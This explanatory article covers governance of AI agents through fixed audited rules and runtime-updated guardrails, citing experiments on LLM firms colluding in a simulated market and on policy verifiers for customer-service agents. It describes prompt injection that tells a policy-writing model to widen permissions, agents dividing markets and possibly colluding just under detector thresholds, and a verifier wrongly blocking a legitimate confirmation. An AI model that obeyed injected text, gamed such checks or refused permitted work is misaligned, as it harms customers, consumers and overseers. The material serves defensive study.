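# Two-tier governance of AI systems: audited fixed rules combined with rules updated during operation

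## What the two tiers are and what each costs

Two-tier governance divides the rules for a deployed AI system by how often they change. The slow tier contains rules that people review and audit before they take effect and seldom change afterwards. The fast tier contains rules, settings or classifiers (programs that sort inputs or actions into acceptable and unacceptable) that an operator may change during operation, in days or minutes, without repeating the full review. The division matters most for AI agents, in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, because an agent will sooner or later do something that nobody anticipated when writing the rules.

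Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent that may issue refunds of up to €100 without a person's approval. Some customers discover that the agent will refund a €400 order as four separate €100 refunds. The shop can wait for the committee that reviews refund rules once a month, and lose money in the meantime, or an engineer can add a rule the same afternoon that allows one refund per order per day, and risk turning away customers who really did receive two broken lamps. In a two-tier design, the €100 limit belongs to the slow tier and the engineer's rule to the fast tier. The committee decides beforehand what kinds of rule the engineer may add alone.

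The evidence below on how such arrangements work comes, in order, from a market experiment with a fixed rulebook, designs for compiled, editable and verified rules, a failed security update, a design for staged safety patches, changes to live chatbots, the safeguards of frontier AI developers, and laws that allow changes to be approved in advance.

### Enforcing rules and updating them

Runtime enforcement means checking a system's actions against rules while the system operates, whereas runtime updating means changing the rules themselves during operation. People easily confuse the two because the same software often does both, but enforcement can exist without updating. A guardrail is a component outside the model that allows, blocks or escalates the model's inputs, outputs or actions. The shop's guardrail could apply the €100 limit to every payment for ten years without anyone editing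 it, and it would let the split refunds through every time. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a design in which an agent must present signed evidence from independent sources before an irreversible action goes ahead. The paper concedes that this design guarantees faithful enforcement of the stated policy but leaves the organisation responsible for whether the policy is right.

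Four arrangements cover most of what operators can do:

- Fixed rules merely stated to the model. The shop writes the €100 limit into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The model usually complies, but nothing stops the payment when a customer talks it out of the limit.
- Fixed rules, enforced. A guardrail checks each refund before it reaches the payment system. No conversation can raise the limit, and the split refunds continue until the next review.
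- Rules updated freely. The engineer, or another model, may rewrite any rule at any time, and the guardrail enforces the newest version. The split refunds stop the same afternoon. The €100 limit could disappear just as quickly, through a slip or because somebody deceived whoever writes the updates.
- A slow tier with a fast tier. The guardrail enforces both sets of rules, and the engineer may change only the fast set, within bounds that have been through review.

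*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) measured the effects of enforcement and updating separately. Progent is a guardrail that keeps a list of the tool calls an agent may make for a task and blocks all others. A language model drafts the list from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. The paper tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads, using an agent that ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Without a defence, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded. A list fixed at the start of the task reduced this to 2.5%, and a list updated during the task, with every proposed change accepted, reduced it to 1.0%. Nearly all of the security gain therefore came from enforcement, while updating improved security slightly more and also helped the agent finish its legitimate tasks.

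### What a policy engine checks

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, set out what the enforcing component, their "policy engine", has to look at. The central notion is the path: the sequence of steps that an agent has taken on a task so far, each with its input and output. A policy is then a function of four things,

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1],

where A is the agent's identity, P the path so far, s\* the action that the agent proposes to take next, and Σ a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read confidential data. The result is the probability that taking s\* would violate the policy. Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, so that an auditor who supplies the same inputs gets the same result.

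In the split refund, each of the four payments looks harmless on its own, so a rule must take in the path to detect that they were all made on one order. Ordinary access control, in which an agent either has permission to issue refunds or does not, is the special case that ignores the path and returns only 0 or 1. A system prompt is not a policy in this sense, because it makes bad paths less likely but does not evaluate anything.

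The engine combines the results of all the policies into one score,

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…,

which is the probability of at least one violation, provided that the violations are independent of each other. Depending on the score, the engine lets the action pass, steers it (by pausing for a person's approval, for instance) or blocks it and ends the task. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, adds finer outcomes, among them narrowing the agent's permissions and modifying the action. For a disputed €400 refund, the engine could pay €100 at once and send the rest to a human colleague.

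Adding a policy to the fast tier can raise the combined score but never lower it, because every factor in the formula is at most 1. Twenty policies that each put the chance of a violation at 5% give a combined score of 64%, which may well stop an action that no single policy would have stopped. A team that adds a rule after every incident can therefore paralyse its agent even if each rule is reasonable on its own. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new policy in flag-only mode first. The engine then calculates and logs the scores without acting on them, and the operator compares them with a sample of real paths before switching enforcement on. Their framework is conceptual, and they report no experiments. The commercial engine they use as an illustration uses severity ratings as scores, and nobody has yet calibrated these against actual violations.

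An engine that checks an action before it happens can prevent a violation, while one that checks afterwards can only record it and raise an alarm. An organisation that rents an agent from another company and receives only logs can only check afterwards. Even a good advance check misses problems that start once the action is under way. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of guardrail on simulated robots in 1,000 randomised trials. The methods that checked actions against rules were about equally good at filtering them in advance, but only the one that kept monitoring during execution detected violations that arose then. It detected 61.3% of them, and the others detected none. That system also keeps its rules outside the robot's planning software, so an operator can change them without rewriting the agent. This makes a fast tier technically easy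 but leaves open who should be allowed to use it.

### The tighten-only rule

The most common safeguard on a fast tier restricts the direction of change. Let S be the set of actions that the slow tier permits and F the set that the fast tier permits at a given moment. Under a tighten-only rule,

permitted actions = S ∩ F.

An action goes ahead only if both tiers permit it, so whatever an operator puts into F, the permitted actions are always a subset of S. When the engineer adds the one-refund-per-day rule, F shrinks and the agent may do less. If a careless or malicious update sets F to "everything", the agent may do exactly what S permits, and the €100 limit still applies. The argument for letting fast updates skip the full review is that the most permissive state they can produce has already been through one.

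Cloud computing has long used a similar rule. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets a company set central "service control policies" over its departments' accounts, and defines the effective permissions as the "logical intersection" of the central and local policies. Two details of this system also apply to AI governance. First, the central policies do not apply to the company's management account, so whoever controls that account is not bound by them. Second, AWS strongly advises against applying a central policy to the whole organisation without thorough testing, because a restriction on every department can disrupt them all at once.

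Progent uses a stricter version. An update from list P to list P′ takes effect automatically only if it allows no tool call that P did not, or A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, makes the comparison. An attacker may deceive the language model that drafts the update, but the solver will still detect any widening and hold it for approval. Under the intersection rule, S ∩ F, an operator may relax yesterday's emergency block as long as the result stays within the slow tier. Progent instead compares each update with the previous list, so even removing a mistaken block needs approval.

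Progent also has fixed "generic" policies that apply to all tasks, but these take priority over the task's list instead of intersecting with it. Later updates therefore cannot allow a call that the generic policy forbids or block one that it expressly allows. A fast tier that worked this way could not have stopped the split refunds if the slow tier had expressly allowed refunds of up to €100.

The tighten-only rule delays the right response when a new situation calls for permitting more. Say a manufacturer recalls a €250 heater and the shop owes every buyer the full price today. The slow tier forbids refunds above €100 and fast updates cannot raise that limit, so somebody has to convene the committee or approve each payment by hand. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a more restrictive case: if a guardrail vendor ships a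 fixed list of action types that omits refunds, the customer cannot govern a refund agent at all until the vendor's next release. In their own design, the engine refuses an unknown action, records the attempt and shows it to an operator, who decides whether to define it.

Blocking can also do harm, so S ∩ F guarantees that the agent may do less, but not that it does less harm. A wrongly refused refund leaves a customer out of pocket. In Salfeld-Nebgen's medical example, where an agent prescribes controlled drugs, a wrongly refused action could leave a patient untreated. Kaptein and colleagues hold that an engine should default to blocking when it fails, wherever regulation requires guarantees. Oswal and Cadeddu built their engine that way, and list as a drawback that every outage causes a wave of refusals. Restrictions can also lead an agent to act in ways nobody anticipated. An agent that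 can no longer give refunds may start handing out store credit, under rules that nobody wrote with fraud in mind.

### Who approves a change, how long it lasts and how to undo it

Besides the direction of change, a designer has to choose what the fast tier may change. A number such as a daily limit is easy to test and reverse, but a new classifier may behave differently in thousands of cases that nobody listed. The simplest fast tier is a kill switch, because the only thing anyone can get wrong is when to press it. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the engine checks the switch's state before every action, so an operator can stop an agent at its next step.

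Approval takes little of a reviewer's time if few changes need it. In the Progent experiments, only 6% of the updates widened the agent's permissions, and the solver approved the rest. When a human reviewed the initial list and every widening, the success rate of attacks fell from 1.0% to zero. That is close to a best case, because the experimenters assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never, for example, let the agent send money to an arbitrary recipient. Kaptein and colleagues doubt that real reviewers, who have a lot of context to read and little time, do much more than approve whatever they are shown.

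Expiry can reduce or increase an agent's freedom, depending on what expires. Tallam counts only unexpired permissions towards what an agent may do, and Salfeld-Nebgen gives each piece of evidence an expiry time, after which the agent has to collect it again. In both designs, a lapse leaves the agent with less freedom, which is the cautious direction. When an emergency block lapses, the agent regains freedom. If the one-refund-per-day rule lapses after two weeks and the committee has not met, the split refunds come back. If it never lapses, a rule that one engineer wrote in an afternoon becomes permanent without a review. An expiry date on a block therefore works best as a deadline for the slow tier to adopt the rule, amend it or drop it. Adoption also matters because, while the rule exists only in the fast tier, the next fast update can delete it without breaching S ∩ F.

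Rollback undoes a change by restoring the previous version of the rules, so that version must have been kept. Kaptein and colleagues have the engine log the policy version in force at every step. Oswal and Cadeddu never overwrite a definition, so an old record of a "refund" still points to what the word meant when the record was made. Rollback restores only the rules and does not recover money the shop paid out under a faulty one.

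### The price of delay and the price of haste

How much review a change deserves depends on what waiting costs and on what a bad change costs. A rough sum puts the two side by side:

expected cost of an update = harm per day × days of delay + chance of a faulty update × damage.

These figures are invented. Suppose an unfixed failure does 10 units of harm a day and a faulty update does 1,000. If a thirty-day review leaves a 1% chance that the update is faulty, the expected harm is 10 × 30 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 310 units. Releasing the update within an hour avoids almost all the harm from delay, but if the chance of a fault is then 10%, the expected harm from faults is 100 units. A staged rollout sends the update to a small share of systems first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the update has the same 10% chance of a fault, and the trial takes half a day, exposes 1% of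 systems and catches 90% of faults. The expected harm is 5 units from the delay, 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 from faults the trial misses and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.9 from faults it catches, or about 16 in total.

Now suppose the failure is minor, causing 0.1 units of harm a day, and the review is better, missing only 0.1% of faults.

| Way of releasing the update | Harm of 10 a day, review misses 1% | Harm of 0.1 a day, review misses 0.1% |
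|---|---|---|
| Thirty-day review | 310 | 4 |
| Release within an hour | about 100 | about 100 |
| Half-day staged rollout | about 16 | about 11 |

Review now costs less than staged rollout, reversing the earlier order, but only because the harm is minor and the review is better. With minor harm and the weaker review, review would cost 13 and staged rollout would still cost slightly less. With the better review, the two break even at a harm of about a third of a unit a day. This arithmetic supports having two tiers, because urgent and minor failures call for different procedures and a single procedure will be badly wrong for one of them.

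This calculation has a precedent in computer security. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) asked when an administrator should install a security patch, given that the patch may be defective and that attackers may exploit the hole in the meantime. In their model, the chance that a patch will turn out to be bad falls over time as other people try it, while the chance of a break-in rises. The model has the administrator install the patch as soon as the expected cost of patching is no higher than the expected cost of not patching. They also checked 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public vulnerability database. Of these, 112 had a patch, and vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). Based on the shape of the data, they suggested waiting ten or thirty days before installing a patch.

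Those data also cast doubt on the invented figure that a half-day trial catches 90% of faults. For the 20 bad patches, the median time until a problem was announced was 17.5 days, and none was announced in less than a day. The 90% figure is plausible only if faults show up at once, as crashes do. A refund rule that quietly turns away honest customers may go unnoticed for weeks. Most of the remaining cost of the staged rollout, 10 units out of 16, comes from faults that the trial misses, so better detection would reduce the cost far more than a smaller trial group would. Beattie and colleagues add in a footnote that waiting would work much less well if everyone did it, since somebody has to find the faults. In a staged rollout, the trial group does this.

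The sum covers only one update, but a fast tier that changes every week risks a faulty update 52 times a year. The sum also leaves out the harm that an emergency block does while it is in force. If the one-refund-per-day rule costs honest customers more each day than the fraud costs the shop, the shop would do better to wait for the committee. Auditing is left out too, although every change adds a version that an auditor has to match to the decisions made under it. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing AI systems inside companies, leaves adaptive policies to future work and warns that adaptability has to be balanced against predictability and auditability.

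The most serious omission is deliberate manipulation. A "chance of a faulty update" treats faults as accidents, but faults caused by an attacker who can influence the updates will not occur at a fixed rate. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks, including planted text that told the policy-writing model to allow the attacker's tools, and approved every resulting change. The attacks succeeded only marginally more often than before. This is encouraging, but three methods on one benchmark do not cover everything attackers might try. A tighten-only rule limits the permissions such an attacker can gain, but it does not help against one who wants the system to refuse requests. For example, a rival who floods the shop with staged refund fraud may get the fast tier to cut off refunds for everybody.

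## A fixed public rulebook enforced while AI agents trade: the Cournot market experiment

An experiment published in January 2026 gives some idea of what a slow tier can achieve without a fast one. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models run competing firms in a simulated market. They compared three arrangements: no rules against collusion, rules stated in the prompt, and a public rulebook that software enforced with fines and that never changed during a run. The enforced rulebook greatly reduced collusion, while stating rules in the prompt hardly reduced it.

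### Why the two firms divide the market

The experiment uses a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price follows from the total supply. Two firms can each make two goods, A and B. A unit of A costs Firm 1 $40 and a unit of B costs it $50, while Firm 2 has the opposite costs. The price of each good is

P = 100 − Q/2,

where Q is the number of units that the two firms make between them. In every round, the model running a firm sees up to 30 rounds of past prices, quantities, profits and market shares, reads the notes it wrote to itself earlier, and chooses its quantities. The two models cannot talk to each other.

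If Firm 1 makes only A and Firm 2 makes only B, each can sell 60 units at $70 and earn $1,800 a round. Competition authorities call this market division and treat it as illegal. If the firms compete in both goods instead, they reach the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, where neither can earn more by changing its own quantities. Each then makes about 47 units of the good that costs it less to produce and 27 of the other, the price falls to about $63, and each earns about $1,444.

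Firm 2 could break the division by making 20 units of A, which would earn it an extra $200 in that round and cost Firm 1 $600. But if Firm 1 retaliated and the market became competitive, Firm 2 would be $356 a round worse off than before. A firm that expects retaliation therefore has good reason to stay out of its rival's market, even without an agreement.

Language models do behave this way. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) told pairs of models to maximise long-run profit and ran the market for 50 rounds without telling them how many rounds there would be. Many of the six models divided the market, and a firm that had left a market never returned. In one run with GPT-4.1, each good ended up with a single seller, and consumers' gains from trade were about 27% lower than under competition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reused this set-up and added the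 rules.

### The rulebook and the software that enforces it

The rulebook is a machine-readable file called the manifest, which the system issues before the first round. It lists the five standings a firm can have (active, warned, fined, suspended and credited) and every permitted move between them. All firms start as active. Evidence of collusion first brings a warning, which costs nothing, and then fines. Fines start at 35% of the round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100% if the collusion continues, with a minimum of $200. The last resort is suspension from the market for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

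The manifest also sets out how firms can return to good standing. Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm that stops dividing the market for two rounds earns a credit that it can use to lower its fine by one level. It can return to active standing either through the credited standing or, after a clean record, directly. The designers included these routes because a firm that couldn't regain good standing would have more reason to hide its collusion than to stop.

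The detector, which the paper calls the Oracle, is an ordinary program without a language model. It looks for four signs in the public market data:

- both firms changing their output in the same direction at once;
- the two firms' quantities of a good staying unusually close together for several rounds;
- one firm dominating the sales of a good;
- a firm concentrating its production on one good.

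When a sign crosses its threshold, the detector opens a case, and a procedure written into the manifest requests a change in the firm's standing. The enforcer, called the Controller, makes the change only if the manifest allows it from the firm's current standing. It never alters the quantities a firm chooses. Except during a suspension, the Controller lets a firm divide the market and charges it for doing so, whereas the guardrails in the refund example block an action.

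The Controller records every change it makes or refuses in an append-only log, where the software can add entries but not alter old ones. Each entry includes a cryptographic digest of the manifest. A digest is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and for practical purposes any change to the contents produces a different string. An auditor checking a fine can therefore confirm that a copy of the rulebook is the one that was in force. A second digest covers the exact file, including its spacing. The digests don't prevent anyone from changing the rules or show whether the detector judged the evidence correctly.

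Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues adjusted their rulebook only before the experiment. They derived the detector's thresholds from economic theory and refined them in pilot runs. To set the fines and credits, they screened a few candidate rulebooks, retested the best ones on a second family of models, and varied individual settings to see what each contributed. They then locked the chosen version by its digest, and all the results below come from runs made after the lock.

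### When a fine outweighs the gain

The rulebook rests on a condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ.

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from collusion, p is the probability that the detector's evidence leads to a sanction, and S is the expected loss once it does. In this market, Δπ is $1,800 − $1,444 = $356. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, so the expected fine exceeds the gain if p is above 356/630, or about 56%. The threshold falls to about 26% with a 75% fine ($1,350) and about 20% with a 100% fine. Harsher fines can make up for a weaker detector, but they also make each mistaken fine more costly.

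Both sides of the condition have to cover the same period. In the runs where the Controller intervened, its first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average. By then, a firm that had divided the market from the start would have gained four times $356, or about $1,420. The first sanction is a warning with no fine, and a single 35% fine after it would not recover the gain even if detection were certain. Deterrence therefore depends on repeated and rising fines, which S has to include.

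*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a companion theory paper with the same main title, presents a simpler version without p, in which the sanction only has to exceed the largest gain from breaking the rule. This version assumes that violations are detected. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues also use a scheme by the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom to explain why they expect stated rules to fail. In this scheme, a norm states who must do what and under which conditions, while a rule adds an "or else". A prohibition in a prompt is a norm. It carries no sanction, so S is zero and the deterrence condition fails however closely anyone monitors the firm. A model may still obey because it was trained to follow instructions, but it would do so against its financial interest.

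### Three arms with ninety runs each

In the first arm of the experiment, the prompt contained no rules about competition. In the second, it contained a fixed text, called a constitution, that prohibited coordinating quantities, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that somebody might be monitoring the firm. In the third, the manifest was in force, and each firm received a notice of its standing every round.

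GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, making six pairings. Each pairing played 15 runs per arm, for a total of 90 in each arm.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run on a scale of collusion tiers from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). These tiers are unrelated to the slow and fast tiers of governance. The grade depends on how far concentration and specialisation exceed their values in the competitive equilibrium. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a good, which is 0.5 if two firms sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything. Specialisation measures how unevenly a firm splits its production between the two goods. A run counts as severe if, for example, concentration is more than 80% above the competitive level.

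| | No rules | Rules stated in the prompt | Rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average concentration above competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Average total profit of the two firms | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the mean collusion tier in all six pairings. The stated rules had mixed effects. The mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with two copies of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

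A test that counts each pairing as one observation gives p = 0.031, the lowest value possible with six pairings. This is reasonable evidence that enforcement works in this market. Tests that treat all 90 runs as independent give p-values of around 10⁻¹⁴, but these greatly overstate the strength of the evidence, because runs of the same models with the same prompts resemble each other.

Across the 90 runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it refused another 244 requests for suspension because the collusion had not lasted long enough. Only nine runs passed without any sanction. The firms received nearly five fines per run, so they clearly did not calculate in advance that collusion would be unprofitable. Many seem to have colluded, lost money and then changed their behaviour, and some hardly changed it at all. In one run, a firm operated by GPT-5 Mini had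 paid $3,028 in fines by round 25 and still had no clean rounds.

Total profit was 16% lower under enforcement than without rules. The drop includes both the fines and the profit lost through reduced collusion, and the experimenters do not separate the two. Fines probably explain only part of it, because profit fell by $13,014, while the 4.7 fines in an average run would total about $8,500 even if each had taken a full $1,800.

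### Enforcement or feedback?

Comparing the second and third arms nearly isolates the value of enforcing a fixed rulebook over only stating it. But firms in the enforced arm also received notices that gave their own standing and their rival's and advised them to diversify across the two goods, while the constitution firms saw was the same text every round. Some of the improvement may come from the information and advice in the notices. An arm with the notices but without the fines would have shown how much.

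A smaller experiment imposed penalties without explaining them. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices over 300 rounds. Garra measured the outcome with an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The index was 0.569 when the prompt told the agents not to undermine profitability. A warning that the market was under observation reduced it to 0.242. In a separate condition, a hidden regulator subtracted a penalty that grew with past overcharging, and the index fell to 0.080. The agents saw only their reduced profits, and Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they had recognised a regulator. Financial penalties can therefore lower prices even when agents are not told about them. Garra calls the results exploratory, with only seven runs per condition and a single model.

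In Garra's experiment the warning alone removed more than half of the excess, so stated rules can help. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Two GPT-5-mini agents that valued future profit set prices 57% above the competitive level. After an instruction to avoid collusion, which did not explain how, their prices were 29% below it. In the Cournot experiment, the same model colluded more under the constitution. The agents there chose quantities rather than prices, and the wording of the rules was also different. The constitution combined a ban on market division with an instruction that each firm set the quantities that maximise its own profit. Neither study tested whether these differences explain the opposite results.

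The Cournot result therefore shows only that one prohibition failed to bind several models in one market. Prohibitions in prompts may work in other cases, but their effect is so hard to predict that an operator has reason not to rely on them. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) also reports that it took considerable effort to stop agents based on DeepSeek-R1 from colluding, and proposes that firms should have to demonstrate competitive behaviour in simulations before using such agents. Keppo and colleagues add that a firm that profits from collusion has little incentive to add such a prohibition, and that a regulator may be unable to verify that it did.

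### What the collusion score leaves out

The detector measures concentration and specialisation, and the experimenters used the same two measures to grade the runs. A lower grade shows that firms responded to what the rulebook penalised, but it doesn't show that prices fell, which is what consumers care about. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that the agents in the earlier study often settled on about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. If both firms do this with the costs given above, each specialising in a different good, the run counts as severe collusion because specialisation is extreme. But together the firms produce 85 units of each good, so the price is $57.50, which is lower than the competitive price of about $63.

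Something similar seems to have happened in the new experiment, judging by the firms' profits. Without rules, the two firms together earned as much per run as they would in about 28 rounds of competitive play. At least one run lasted 25 rounds. If every run lasted that long, their profits were at most about 11% above the competitive level, whereas a perfect division of the market would have raised them by 25%. The firms were dividing the market, but they overcharged customers much less than the word "severe" implies. Lin and colleagues likewise found that many of their models could divide the market, but only a few also restricted output at consumers' expense.

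### Gaming fixed thresholds and revising the rulebook

A firm that learns where the thresholds lie can collude just below them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list this as a limitation of their design and cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Under the published settings, a fined firm can obtain relief only if concentration is no higher than 0.65, compared with about 0.54 in the competitive equilibrium. If each firm makes 46 units of its cheaper good and 14 of the other, concentration is about 0.64, just under the limit. The price stays at the monopoly level of $70, and each firm earns $1,660, keeping about 60% of the gain from full collusion. The separate check on specialisation might catch them, depending on its threshold. Average concentration in the enforced runs was about 0.63, but the average doesn't indicate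 whether any firm was aiming for the limit.

In a two-tier system, an operator who noticed this pattern could lower the limit to 0.60 the same day. We can't tell from this experiment whether that would help, because the rules never changed during operation. Pierucci and colleagues fixed the structure by design and describe it as the unchanging background to the agents' interaction. To measure the benefit of updating the rules, an experimenter would have to let firms find a gap in the rulebook, close it during some runs but not others, and compare the results. The comparison should also include mistaken fines. A limit below 0.54 would punish firms for competing normally, so the audited fixed rules would need to set both a minimum and a maximum for any limit updated during operation.

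Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call for research into "meta-governance rules for safe institutional updates", which would set who may revise the rulebook and how. They suggest deliberately searching for loopholes and publishing every revision as an explicit comparison of the old and new manifests. Pierucci and colleagues would go further and train a program to predict from past results which rulebooks work. This idea is related to the rule sets discussed below that learn from feedback, such as VEPA. Neither paper specifies who should approve a revision or what tests it must pass.

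An operator could use the log to conduct a version of the flag-only trial described earlier without new runs, by counting the fines that a proposed rulebook would have imposed in old ones. But the firms in those runs chose their quantities under the old rules, so the operator cannot learn from the log how they would have behaved under the new ones. A revision that changes incentives therefore also needs fresh runs with live agents.

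## Rules compiled before deployment and rules read during it: PolicyGuide, PolicyGuard and editable guard models

The rulebook in the Cournot experiment was a file that software could apply directly. Most organisations write their policies in prose for human staff, so something has to interpret them before a guardrail can apply them. A language model can do this once, before deployment, by compiling the policy into a checklist or workflow that people can inspect. Alternatively, a guard model (a guardrail that is itself a machine-learning model) can do it at every request, when it reads the current rules along with the message or action it has to judge. To change a compiled rule properly, an operator has to compile and check the policy again, whereas an edit to the text that a guard model reads takes effect with the next request.

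### Turning a policy into a checklist or a workflow

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) presents a checker for customer-service agents. Its main example is a fictional airline's 167-line policy, which contains 43 requirements. A program can check 14 of these, such as the limit of five passengers per booking, using only the details of the proposed tool call. The other 29 depend on the conversation or on data that the agent should have looked up earlier. For example, checking whether the customer has agreed to a change requires the conversation, because the call to the booking system is the same either way.

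Before deployment, a language model sorts the agent's tools into those that only read data and those that change it, and writes a checklist for each data-changing tool. A reviewing model then compares the checklists with the policy and corrects them. During operation, another language model, the verifier, checks every data-changing call before it runs. It receives the conversation, the original policy and the checklist, marks each item as met or not met, and either passes the call or blocks it with a short message about what is missing. It is instructed to treat the original policy as authoritative and the checklist as a guide, so an unmet item does not always block the call.

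*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a second system from the same researchers, compiles more of the policy. It turns the policy into a workflow graph of steps such as "ask for the customer's ID" or "authorise the booking". Each step has a condition for counting as done and a link to what follows. A language model drafts the graph in stages, and software checks, among other things, that every step is reachable and that the data-changing tools have authorisation steps. The pipeline allows one attempt to repair a faulty part and then freezes the result. The airline's graph has 158 steps, 11 of which authorise a change.

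PolicyGuide's verifier runs before the agent answers each customer message. It starts from the step the request had reached, moves past every step whose condition the conversation satisfies, and stops at the first step whose condition is not satisfied. The agent then receives an instruction to carry out that step. Ordinary code stores each request's position, so the record does not depend on the model's memory.

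### A flight change without the customer's agreement

Suppose a customer asks to move a Tuesday flight to Wednesday. The policy requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it, but the agent finds a Wednesday flight and calls the booking-change tool without asking.

PolicyGuard acts only when the agent makes that call. The verifier finds no confirmation in the conversation and blocks the call before it reaches the booking system. It sends the agent an instruction to present the new flight and the price difference and ask for confirmation. Once the customer agrees, the agent calls the tool again, and the verifier repeats the whole check before allowing the call.

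At the customer's first message, PolicyGuide's verifier opens a request at the start of the graph and, because the customer hasn't yet been identified, instructs the agent to ask who they are. Over the following messages, it directs the agent to look up the booking, check that the ticket allows changes, settle the payment and present a summary. The verifier authorises the change only after the customer agrees. If the agent calls the tool before then, the software removes the call and runs the verifier again to produce a correction.

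Either verifier can misjudge what it reads. In one PolicyGuard test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the verifier blocked the call because the reply was not the literal word "yes", although the policy does not require that. The agent completed this task in all four attempts without PolicyGuard and in only one with it.

### What the compiled checks achieve

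Both papers use τ²-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers make some requests that the agent should refuse and others that it should carry out. On their main measure, a task counts only if the agent succeeds in all four attempts. The table gives the results with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier.

| Tasks solved in all four attempts | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
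| With PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| With PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

On the airline tasks, PolicyGuard also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 72% to 78% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 48% to 60%. PolicyGuide reached 78% with Claude and 68% with Gemini.

PolicyGuide may have gained so much in telecom because many of the requirements there depend on the order of steps. Kang and colleagues classified 27 of the 50 telecom requirements this way, against 2 of 43 for the airline and 1 of 28 in retail. Much of telecom support also involves guiding customers through settings on their own phones, so there may be no tool call for PolicyGuard to intercept. The case for PolicyGuide, the more elaborate system, is weak in the other two domains. Its lead over PolicyGuard on the airline tasks could be due to chance, as could both systems' gains in retail. PolicyGuard was also slightly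 better at refusing forbidden airline requests, succeeding on all 24 such tasks against 22 for PolicyGuide.

An agent can solve a customer's problem without following the required procedure. Two of the researchers independently listed the steps the telecom policy requires and their order, then checked 160 PolicyGuide runs against the list they agreed on. The agent solved the customer's problem in 142 runs, but in 52 of those it skipped a required step or took one out of order. It both solved the problem and followed the procedure in 56% of all PolicyGuide runs, compared with 17.5% for the agent alone and 13% with PolicyGuard.

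To find out what compiling contributes, Kang and colleagues removed parts of PolicyGuide and reran the tests on 40 retail tasks and 40 telecom tasks.

| Tasks solved in all four attempts | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Graph in the agent's prompt, no verifier | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Verifier with the policy text, no graph | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
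| Verifier with the graph | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

The last two rows come close to a direct comparison of compiled rules with plain text, because in both the verifier runs at the same moments and returns the same kind of instruction. The graph added 10 points in airline, 15 in retail and 32.5 in telecom. The retail gain is uncertain because PolicyGuide beat the unaided agent by 15 points on these 40 tasks but by less than 2 on the full set of 114. Simply giving the agent the graph helped little and made retail results worse. Stating the rules in the prompt similarly had little effect in the Cournot experiment.

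PolicyGuard's checklist made a smaller difference. Compared with a verifier that had the policy text but no checklist, it added 10 points with GPT 5.4, 4 with Sonnet 4.6 and 10 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only the GPT 5.4 result is clearly distinguishable from chance. Access to the conversation mattered far more. When Kang and colleagues withheld the conversation from the verifier without the checklist, the agent completed none of 104 attempts at legitimate changes, compared with 26% when that verifier could read it.

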